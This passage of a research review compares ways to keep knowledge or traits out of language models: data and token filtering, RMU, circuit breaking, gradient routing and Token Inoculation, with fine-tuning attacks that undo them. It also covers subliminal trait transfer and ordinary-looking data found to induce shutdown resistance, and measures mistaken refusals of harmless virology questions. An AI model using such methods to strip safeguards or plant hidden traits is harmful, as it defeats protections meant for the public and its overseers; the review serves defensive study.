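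The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Each fine-tuning step covered 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is between two and three steps, and 0.15 million is between three and four. At the largest size, RMU's advantage over filtering alone is about one step. The advantage of suppression during pretraining is about 49 steps, which is too large for the step size to matter. The table also cannot show whether RMU is better than filtering, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model.

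Question scores show more clearly what RMU had done. Glarou and Jaggi measured the average loss per token on the correct answers to medical questions, without showing the models any answer options. At 521 million weights, filtering alone raised this loss by 1.37 over the unfiltered model's, while filtering and RMU together raised it by 5.35. About four steps of fine-tuning reduced the second increase to 1.63. Four steps cannot have taught the model much medicine, so nearly all of RMU's additional effect must have been suppression.

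Further training also reversed much of the suppression applied during pretraining, although it took ten times as many steps. Suppression had raised the question loss by 5.33. After about 39 steps, when the model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text, that increase had fallen to 2.32, and roughly three quarters of what the method had added to the effect of filtering was gone.

The stage of training at which developers intervene therefore matters, and post-training alone seems a poor way to keep knowledge from someone who can retrain the model. But the stage cannot explain why removing knowledge and suppressing toxic behaviour may work differently, because Maini and colleagues also applied their filter before the model learned, and it did not consistently make their assistants harder to retrain.

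### Two very different figures for filtering

Filtering looks weak in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, where further training on 0.10 million tokens undid it. It looks strong in the biology study, where filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens. The studies differ in what they measured, model size, what the filters left behind and how the researchers carried out the attacks.

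Only the first of these differences has been tested directly. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each filtered model until it matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text, then gave it medical questions. The filtered model with 521 million weights had come no closer to answering them, as its loss on correct answers had gone from 1.37 above the unfiltered model's to 1.54 above. At that gap, it gave each token of a correct answer a probability nearly five times lower than the unfiltered model did, on a geometric average. The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

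This confirms that a model can regain the style of a subject's papers long before its facts. Part of the remaining gap may have another cause, since a few steps on research papers also made the model slightly worse at questions on other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi did not run this check at 1.03 billion weights or report how much text would close the gap on questions. Their result makes the two studies compatible, but it does not show that the effect of filtering in their models would have lasted through anything close to 305 million tokens of further training.

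What the filters left behind may matter as much. Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its perplexity was therefore about 23% higher, which left an attacker very little to restore through fine-tuning. By its own standard, the filter had missed few documents. It removed 99% of the medical documents in a test set, about the same recall as the biology filter.

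But medicine is a much broader subject than the one in the biology study, and it overlaps more with the text left in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medical text excludes general biology, veterinary medicine, psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, so their filter kept text on these subjects. A model trained on that text has already learned much of the vocabulary of a medical paper. To test whether this explains the quick recovery, someone would have to vary the breadth of the filter and repeat the attack. Glarou and Jaggi say they did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier.

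Model size is a less promising explanation. As models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. The trend might reverse before models reach the scale of the biology models, which were nearly seven times larger than the largest of these and had trained on more than 25 times as much text, but nothing in the available results suggests that it does.

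The attacks also differed in ways that could make filtering look weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study and stronger in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Glarou and Jaggi took their fine-tuning and test text from the same collection of papers, so anything a model learned about the style of those papers improved its score. O'Brien and colleagues tested on questions, which look nothing like the papers in their attack. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that restored each model fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model.

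Such choices can have large effects. When Glarou and Jaggi used a different optimiser for both pretraining and fine-tuning, the text needed to undo filtering in their smallest model rose from 0.13 to 0.27 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing Wikipedia text into their attack, but this did not improve it. The biology models are public, so someone could run a more thorough search. Until then, the 305 million tokens measure only how well filtering resists one reasonable attack, which may not be the best one.

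### The cost of attack data

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training text, and estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. This argument applies only to safeguards that ordinary text cannot undo. It does not apply to circuit breaking, which an attacker can undo by training the model on Wikipedia text, without any biology papers.

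The more data an attacker needs to collect, the better protected a filtered model is, but the estimates above of how much is needed differ enormously. The 24,453 papers in the biology attack averaged about 6,200 tokens each. At that length, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 340, which anyone could collect by hand. Collecting the data becomes a real obstacle if restoring useful answers takes tens of thousands of papers and only specialists can recognise the right ones. The medical experiments cannot settle this, because medical papers are plentiful and free.

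Filtering also does not make the removed documents harder to obtain. Those in the biology study came from large public collections, and most are presumably still online. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter removed, which suggests that they saw some value in making others repeat the sorting. The argument for filtering is strongest for knowledge that few people have written down, because an attacker would need experts to write the text, not just find it.

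The argument barely applies to toxicity. Ten toxic examples written by a language model, rather than by experts, were enough to partly undo REPO.

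## How many documents teach a fact, and how many teach a manner

The hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues depends partly on the claim that few documents teach a precise fact, while many teach a manner. If so, the same filter could remove almost all the documents that teach a fact and still leave plenty of insults for a model to learn from.

### What a missed document costs

Suppose a filter has a 98% chance of catching each document it should remove, independently of the others. If a fact appears in ten documents, the filter has a 0.98^10, or about 82%, chance of catching all ten. About 18% of such facts therefore remain in at least one document, though fewer than 2% remain in more than one. A manner that appears in 50,000 documents remains in about 1,000 of them.

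| Documents containing the item | Average left at 98% recall | Chance of at least one left | Average left at 99.8% recall | Chance of at least one left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | almost certain | 100 | almost certain |

At a given recall, the filter removes the same share of documents in every row, but the number left may or may not be enough to learn from. A model may not retain a fact that appears once among billions of tokens, whereas 1,000 rude documents give it many examples to learn from. This makes filtering more effective for rare facts, but not for facts in general, because a fact that appears in a hundred documents usually survives the 98% filter.

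However, real filters do not miss documents at random. The biology study's keyword filter, for example, passes every document that states a fact using only one listed term, and documents that share a fact may also share their wording. If all ten documents were copies of one text, the filter would catch all of them or none, and only 2% of facts would survive, each with all ten documents. Recall may also be lower than average for some kinds of document. If a fact appeared mainly in forum posts, and the filter caught only 80% of those, the chance of at least one post surviving would be 89%. The 18% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

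The calculation also assumes that a document either teaches something or does not, but a model can build up an ability from fragments. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues described GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on millions of web pages. They had filtered out pages in other languages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, according to notes on the paper. That is perhaps one and a half million words, in scraps such as a French saying quoted by an English writer. Given suitable examples in the prompt, the model still showed a basic command of French. Thousands of sentences each teach a little of a language, so in this respect French is more like a manner than a fact.

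### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford give the French example as a reason to filter single tokens. A document filter must either discard a whole English page to remove one French sentence or leave the sentence in. They tested token filtering on medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

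Medical content was spread widely through this corpus. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, and 37% of documents were more than one-tenth medical. Some of this spread is probably error, since a classifier that occasionally mislabels a token will find a "medical" one in most long documents. Even so, a subject can be widespread when each of its facts is rare. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those were medical, so filtering by document also removed much harmless text.

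Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that are easier to interpret. They identified 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on the labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on its context. The classifier's F1 score on web pages was 0.894.

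They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for later words, but training does not reward it for predicting that token. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences coherent but may let the model learn something about medical words from their surroundings. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

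With models of 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. They expressed the effect on medicine as a slowdown in effective compute:

slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_unfiltered

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. A model trained without medical tokens was therefore no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

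The 7,000-fold slowdown is only an approximate figure. When training text grows in proportion to a model's size, computation grows roughly with the square of the size. A 30-fold slowdown then corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one of about 22 million. The second model is much smaller than any in the main series, so the 7,000 figure may depend on how the trend continues below the sizes mainly studied.

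It also measures prediction, which token filtering affects directly. A model that was never trained to produce the word "catheter" will give it a low probability even if it could infer what the word means. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure favours masking, and they also tested their largest models on questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering gave lower scores than document filtering on one of these sets and on the medical part of MMLU, but the difference was far smaller than that between 7,000 and 30. The exams may understate the difference, because scores near chance can't fall much further.

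The methods differed more clearly in written answers. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models with token filtering answered common health questions correctly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). Document filtering reduced accuracy less. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model confused a cold with cold weather but still mentioned coughing and sneezing. The model trained with token removal described a cold only as a lack of heat, apparently having lost the medical meaning of the word.

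### When the labels are wrong

To find out how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford reversed a random share of their classifier's labels and trained new models on the result. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Reversing 5% of its labels would raise that to about 15%:

0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.95 ≈ 0.149

Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, though further increases did progressively less harm. This fits the missed-document calculation, in which the first few documents missed matter most. But random reversals also produce independent errors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a classifier repeatedly misses one kind of text.

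Lowering a poor classifier's threshold could partly compensate for its weakness, because it then removed more medical text, along with more harmless text. Large enough models could still learn most other subjects from what remained, although heavier filtering lowered performance on everything at any given model size. In the earlier illustration, when recall rises from 98% to 99.8%, the share of ten-document facts with at least one document left falls from 18% to 2%. A developer might accept many false positives for that reduction. Waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective.

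Token classifiers also worked well with poor labels. Those trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse filters than those trained on labels for single tokens. When a small classifier labelled the training data for a larger one, the larger token classifier performed better than the small one, but the larger document classifier performed worse. Token classifiers could therefore help with subjects that lack good labels.

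Token filtering works less well against a manner such as insult, because few tokens are specific to it. Rathi and Radford note that a model trained without toxic text will still have seen "toxic" tokens in other contexts. They still expect their results to extend to filtering for character traits, though they did not test this.

### Confining a subject to part of the model

Another way to cope with missed documents is to let the model learn the subject but control which weights store it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed doing this by masking the gradient, the set of adjustments that training calculates for the weights. When the model trains on text about a chosen subject, the mask blocks or reduces the adjustments to some weights, so that the model learns the subject mainly in the others. The developer can then delete the weights that hold the subject. The removable module that AE Studio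 tested with Anthropic works on the same principle.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method to tolerate more labelling errors. They reserved a few attention heads and other units in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as covering that subject could change only the reserved weights. For text labelled as safe, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them. All other text trained the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

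Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, the model tends to use them when it processes an unlabelled document on the unwanted subject. Training then adjusts those weights most, though it could in principle change any weight. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. They checked it by giving a trained model unlabelled text and measuring the adjustments relative to the size of the weights. Text on the unwanted subject changed the reserved weights much more than other text did.

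Their first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove from a model with 64 million weights. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

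For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share of the Spanish got past the filter, although 1% of it was about 7 million tokens. With the reserved weights, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Reserving weights also reduced the model's ability in English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English ability was about what a filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

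In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. One filter removed only articles classified as biology. A stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The reserved-weights method made the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did, at any given level of general ability. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, and resisted retraining about as well. It required 5% or 6% more training computation. Articles on medicine and chemistry evidently teach some biology, which a filter can remove only by discarding all or part of those articles.

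Shilov and colleagues used small models, however, and measured only how well those models predicted text. Spanish is also easy to isolate, because much of its vocabulary never appears in English stories. The researchers did not try to confine a manner to its own weights, which may be harder because a manner shares so much with ordinary text.

The evidence on how model size affects filtering appears to conflict. Shilov and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. A filter with fixed recall misses more documents in a larger corpus, so larger models would need better filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap between them can widen even as both improve at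 medicine. Malicious documents are also written to have an effect, unlike stray medical sentences. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn dangerous abilities from the few examples a filter misses.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Counting the documents that show a manner may miss some that teach it. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to owls, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. If the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control does, the preference has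 passed through the numbers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number frequencies alone can carry the preference. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then replaced every number in a neutral model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists kept nothing of the teacher's order or reasoning, but in three small Pythia models they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In four OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers who shuffled the numbers from larger, instruction-trained models also found that most of the effect disappeared. Where frequencies do carry the signal, it is spread across many documents, so a filter that judges documents one at a time cannot detect it.

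The signal may sometimes be more concentrated. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traced most of the transfer of traits to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would predict differently. Masking those tokens removed most of the effect, much as masking medical tokens removes medical knowledge. But finding them requires the teachers' predictions, which a developer filtering a large corpus does not have.

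A developer may not know which trait to look for either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports, from experiments on favourite colours, that a student model may pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studies a method in which a judge model with a hidden trait scores the student's answers, and the student trains on those answers without reading any text from the judge. The trait can pass through the scores, so filtering the text for mentions of it would not block that route.

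In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its traits. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) instead searched for ordinary-looking data that would produce a chosen behaviour. Their automated methods found 6,575 sets of about 150 examples each, for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One set consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

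In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets correctly named a behaviour that the data produced, against 50% by chance. A leading language model was right in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sampled sets produced. Of all the sets, 72% also affected five other models, but the figure was 53% for the sets whose effects were hardest to predict. The changes were often modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

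If 150 examples can shift a model's manner, the contrast between ten documents and 50,000 is too simple. A manner may need few documents, and it may persist after filtering more because those documents are hard to recognise than because there are many of them. However, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned their models on these examples alone. The same examples would probably have much less influence among hundreds of millions of documents in pretraining.

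### How closely this resembles web text

Subliminal learning is a poor model of how toxicity survives in web text. In the experiments, one teacher model with one preference writes all the training text, and the student usually starts as a copy of the same model. Millions of people with conflicting preferences write web pages, and their writing has no such connection to the model's weights. The toxic documents that a filter misses are also more likely to contain mild, ironic or coded insults than the lists of numbers used in the experiments, and a model can learn a manner from those insults without subliminal learning.

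Tang and colleagues found that transfer was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same model. In that case, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually slight. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

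Transfer can be unreliable even in favourable conditions. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked student models throughout fine-tuning and saw preferences appear briefly, reverse or fail to transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that a trait can disappear when the system prompt (the standing instruction given to a model) differs between training and testing.

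The laboratory procedure is closer to what developers do when they train a model on text from its predecessor. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed traits along chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output. When the first student model picked up a trait, the trait faded only slowly in later ones. Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite toxic web pages, which could also pass on some of that model's habits, although none of these experiments tested this.

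Subliminal learning also does not clearly separate propensities from knowledge. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that earlier studies could not show whether a student had acquired the teacher's preference for an animal or only the concept of the animal. It also cites work in which the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network passed to a student. A specific scientific fact would be a harder test, because a student that had never read the boiling point of ethanol would have to get the figure itself from the data, whereas a teacher that favours owls only has to shift the student's choice among animals it already knows.

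## Whether a model can refuse a subject it has never studied

The case for exposing a model to toxic text rests on the idea that later training can control only what the model has learned to recognise. If that were also true of knowledge, a model that has never read about a subject should be bad at refusing questions on it, just as a model pretrained on clean text was harder to detoxify. Rathi and Radford tested this prediction in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and found that it did not hold for their best filtering method.

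A model that lacks the facts still needs to refuse, because it may otherwise give a confident wrong answer. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their filtered assistants whether lung cancer can be cured, it said yes and recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight.

### Refusing medical questions after filtering

Rathi and Radford first checked whether filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. They trained probes on about two million labelled tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Because the probes learned from labelled medical text, their success shows that a model's activations contain the distinction, but not that the distinction would affect how the model responds.

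The researchers tested refusal on their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights and had already learned to chat. They fine-tuned each model to give a one-sentence refusal to health questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common consumer searches, and to respond normally to general instructions from Alpaca, with anything medical removed. They then tested the models on new prompts from both collections, used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

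The model whose medical tokens had been replaced by a placeholder refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model. The model trained with loss masking, which keeps medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Neither model refused notably more general instructions. The model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing general instructions almost as often as health questions.

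Token removal may have worked less through recognition than because the filtered model had no competing answer to give. In the unfiltered model, refusal had to displace a fluent and often correct medical answer. That model can have refused at most about half of the health questions, since another model refused twice as many. This is a low rate for a model that knew the subject and had just been trained to refuse questions about it. With longer training, both models might have reached a high rate, in which case filtering would affect how quickly a model learns to refuse but not whether it can.

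The poor result for document filtering matters because O'Brien and colleagues also filtered by document, but it seems to depend partly on the form of the refusal. In a second version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence. Token removal again gave much better results than no filtering. This time the document-filtered model did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one on health questions, and it refused few general instructions. It could evidently distinguish health questions from general instructions well enough to choose a token.

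### Unfamiliar words as a signal

Rathi and Radford attribute the difference from toxicity to the words involved. A medical question contains tokens that a filtered model has rarely or never seen, so the model only has to learn to refuse when tokens are unfamiliar. A model trained on clean text has seen nearly all the words in an insult, but in harmless sentences. To recognise the insult, it must judge how the words are being used, and clean text gives it little chance to learn this.

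This would explain why removing medical tokens helped and masking them did not, since masked words still appear in the model's input during training. It might also explain the trouble with document filtering. Many of the documents the filter kept contained a few medical words, so the document-filtered model was exposed to many of these words often enough for them to become familiar, while learning less about medicine than the unfiltered model did.

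Rathi and Radford trained probes on models with 61 million weights to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. This should be hard with a token-filtered model if it treats all medical words as equally unfamiliar. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered and document-filtered ones, although they could still separate either speciality from non-medical text. A developer would therefore struggle to make such a model refuse questions about one removed speciality while answering questions about another.

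Work on unfiltered models supports the claim that unfamiliarity is easy to detect. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of four matched questions to compare refusing because the answer is unknown with refusing because the request is unsafe. Each set had an unanswerable question, usually about something fictional, an unsafe question that a model should decline, and a nearly identical partner for each that a model should answer. In six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, probes separated the unanswerable questions from their partners with 95% to 96% accuracy, but the unsafe questions from theirs with only 82% to 86%.

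The same experiments suggest that refusal based on ignorance may not extend to other dangers. For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues calculated the average change in activations, h, between a question and its harmless partner:

d = average of [h(question to refuse) − h(matched partner)]

The directions for refusing unsafe and unanswerable questions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, so the two kinds of refusal have much in common inside the model. A probe trained on unsafe questions also identified unanswerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on unanswerable questions identified unsafe ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that has learned to refuse what it does not recognise may therefore still answer a dangerous question that it understands. The evidence is indirect, because an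 invented person or document differs from a real subject that a filter has removed from the training data.

An assistant that refuses any question that looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless ones about a new product or an obscure hobby. General instruction datasets like Alpaca contain few such questions, so the refusal experiment would probably not have revealed this problem.

### Marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them

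In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue for keeping the hazardous material. They claim that the better a model knows the answers it must withhold, the more precisely it refuses. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains a finished assistant in two further stages.

The first stage uses 5,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set and 10,000 Wikipedia texts. Each sentence in the papers gets an automatic hazard score, and a special token is placed before those above a threshold, about 40% of them. The second stage uses 2,000 multiple-choice questions on the hazardous material. The model learns to give the correct answer when the token comes just before it, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the token is absent. About 7,000 ordinary examples help it keep its other abilities. Because the provider never supplies the token to the public, users should receive only refusals to questions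 on the hazardous material.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on five assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. To check whether the models also refused harmless questions, they used the virology questions in MMLU, which are close to the hazardous subject. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, their main model, when it had to write its own answers. Each row shows one training run.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
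|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 42.7% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 5.3% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

They measure precision as refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. Calculated from the table, the scores are 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training alone. RMU hardly ever refuses, and 91% of its answers to the hazardous questions were wrong. But wrong answers are not necessarily safe. At least one of three judge models flagged potentially usable detail in 13.8% of RMU's responses, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training alone.

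On multiple-choice questions, Token Inoculation lowered the main model's hazardous score from 79.2% to 17.9%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The model kept about 90% of its original virology score. When Lee and colleagues left out the marking in the first stage, the hazardous score fell only to 36.9%, so the second stage cannot account for the whole effect. The size of the advantage over plain refusal training is less clear. On a combined score for safety and retained virology ability, with a maximum of 1, Token Inoculation reached 0.83. Plain refusal training scored 0.42 in one comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across three runs, and 0.64 in another.

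These comparisons do not show that knowledge makes refusal more precise, because Token Inoculation adds 2,000 examples in which the model answers a hazardous question. Those examples might make the model less likely to refuse questions of any kind, whatever the answers contained. Lee and colleagues therefore kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share of correct answers from 30% to 100%. Models that scored higher on the hazardous questions when given the token also refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs and 0.68 across 15 runs with longer written answers.

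This is moderate evidence for a narrower claim than the one the exposure argument depends on. The researchers controlled the accuracy of the training answers directly, but each model's final knowledge only indirectly. Some runs may have trained better than others, which could improve both the hazardous score and the selectivity. In the runs with longer answers, the correlation with the accuracy they had set was 0.52, with a p-value of 0.045. Training on wrong answers also teaches falsehoods, which is different from leaving a subject out. All the models had already been exposed to the subject in pretraining, and Lee and colleagues did not test a model trained on filtered data.

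### Refusing at all, and refusing only what should be refused

The two papers measure different abilities. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model could refuse questions about medicine while still responding to general instructions. Lee and colleagues tested whether it could refuse questions about hazardous biology while still answering questions on neighbouring subjects. Because those subjects share vocabulary with hazardous biology, unfamiliarity would be a poor guide to which questions to refuse.

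The rate of mistaken refusals depends heavily on which harmless questions are asked. In a separate test of the main model as the public would use it, with Token Inoculation, the model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions, 25.3% of virology questions and 20.4% of general biology questions, but only 0.1% of non-science questions. A test with only non-science questions would have missed nearly all the mistaken refusals. Alpaca without its medical questions is a similarly easy test, so we cannot infer from the good result for token removal how a filtered model would handle questions close to the removed subject.

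How well a filtered model handled unfamiliar questions would probably depend on what the filter removed. If it removed exactly the material that the model should refuse to discuss, any unfamiliar question would also be one to refuse. Real filters, including the biology one, also remove much harmless text, so a model that refused everything unfamiliar might refuse questions on much of the harmless science it had lost. Token-filtered models had difficulty separating neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that later training could not easily correct this.

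The results for medicine and toxicity are therefore compatible. A model apparently doesn't need to have studied a subject to refuse all of it, but familiarity may help it make fine distinctions within the subject. Controlling toxicity nearly always requires such distinctions, because toxic and harmless text use mostly the same words.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues could not test refusal directly, because their biology models had no instruction training. They did test whether later training could stop a filtered model from using facts in the prompt.

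When given a paper's abstract, the filtered models did well on questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from it. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it, so the good scores do not show that the models could use supplied papers for more demanding work.

After O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, the filtered models no longer answered well even when given the abstract. They also became more resistant to worked examples and to shifts in their activations, while their results on other tests stayed about the same. This later training therefore complemented filtering, which limits what a model can recall, by limiting what it can do with text on the subject.

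This result also bears on whether a model must have studied a subject to refuse it. Circuit breaking works only if a model's activations on biology text differ enough from its activations on other text for training to disrupt them selectively. Training did so in models that had seen very little of the target subject in pretraining. However, circuit breaking itself uses examples from the forget domain, so the models had some exposure to the subject before the test.

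No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking even when it uses unrelated text, and the abstract provides the fact that filtering kept out of the training data. In principle, an attacker could do both without teaching the model any biology beyond the passage in the prompt. The filtered models' resistance to long retraining would then offer little protection.

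A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can prevent the fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering would also help such a provider detect attempts to get around its safeguards. Even if a very capable filtered model could learn a missing subject from a few examples in the prompt, it would have to reason about the subject at length, and the written reasoning would give automated monitors more text to inspect.

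### Giving trusted users access

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. A vetted vaccine researcher could then get answers based on the database, while the public used the same model without it.

O'Brien and colleagues did not build such a system. The prompts in their test already contained the one abstract that the model needed. A working system would have to find the right passages and often combine several, which may be difficult for a model with little background in the subject. Circuit breaking would also stop the model from using the database properly. But O'Brien and colleagues applied it through a small set of added weights, so a provider might be able to leave those weights out for trusted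 users.

With Token Inoculation, the provider can instead supply the special token for approved users. With the token, the main model scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio and refused none of the questions. Rathi and Radford propose giving trusted users a separate, fully capable model, which they think a developer could make fairly efficiently by training the filtered model on the removed material.

These arrangements would expose different things if someone stole the weights. A model trained with Token Inoculation still holds the hazardous knowledge, and a thief could reach it by inserting one token, so Lee and colleagues limit their claims to models whose weights stay private. A fully capable model for trusted users would expose the same knowledge without the token. A thief who took only the filtered model would still have to obtain the database or find the missing material elsewhere.

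## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Several explanations remain possible because the evidence for each comes from a different experiment, with its own models, filter and attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question how the effect of filtering differs between kinds of harm.

In their summary of the evidence, they judge that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can protect a model durably, but that filtering out simple propensities or niche scientific topics does not. The finding on niche topics is a complication, because if facts that appear in few documents are the easiest to keep out, a niche topic should be the best case for filtering. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and suspect that the details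 of a filter matter a great deal.

### Two studies that almost form one experiment

None of the studies described so far varies both the target and the intervention within one family of models. Tice and colleagues come closest, because they built on the unfiltered biology model and kept its design and amount of training text. Their filter for discussion of AI removed a similar share of the text to the strong biology filter. Together, the two teams have filtered out one knowledge target and one propensity target, each from a model with 6.9 billion weights.

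Nobody has run the same tests on both filtered models. The biology models had no safety training, the teams used different text in the last phase of base training, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs with other random seeds.

Both teams have released their models, so a first step that needs little compute would be to give the biology models the post-training that Tice and colleagues used, then attack both sets of models in the same way. The main part of that post-training covered about 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 1.7 × 10^20 operations for each model. With one model per condition, the result could not show how much of a difference was due to chance, but it would still be the best evidence available on the question.

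### A comparison with both targets

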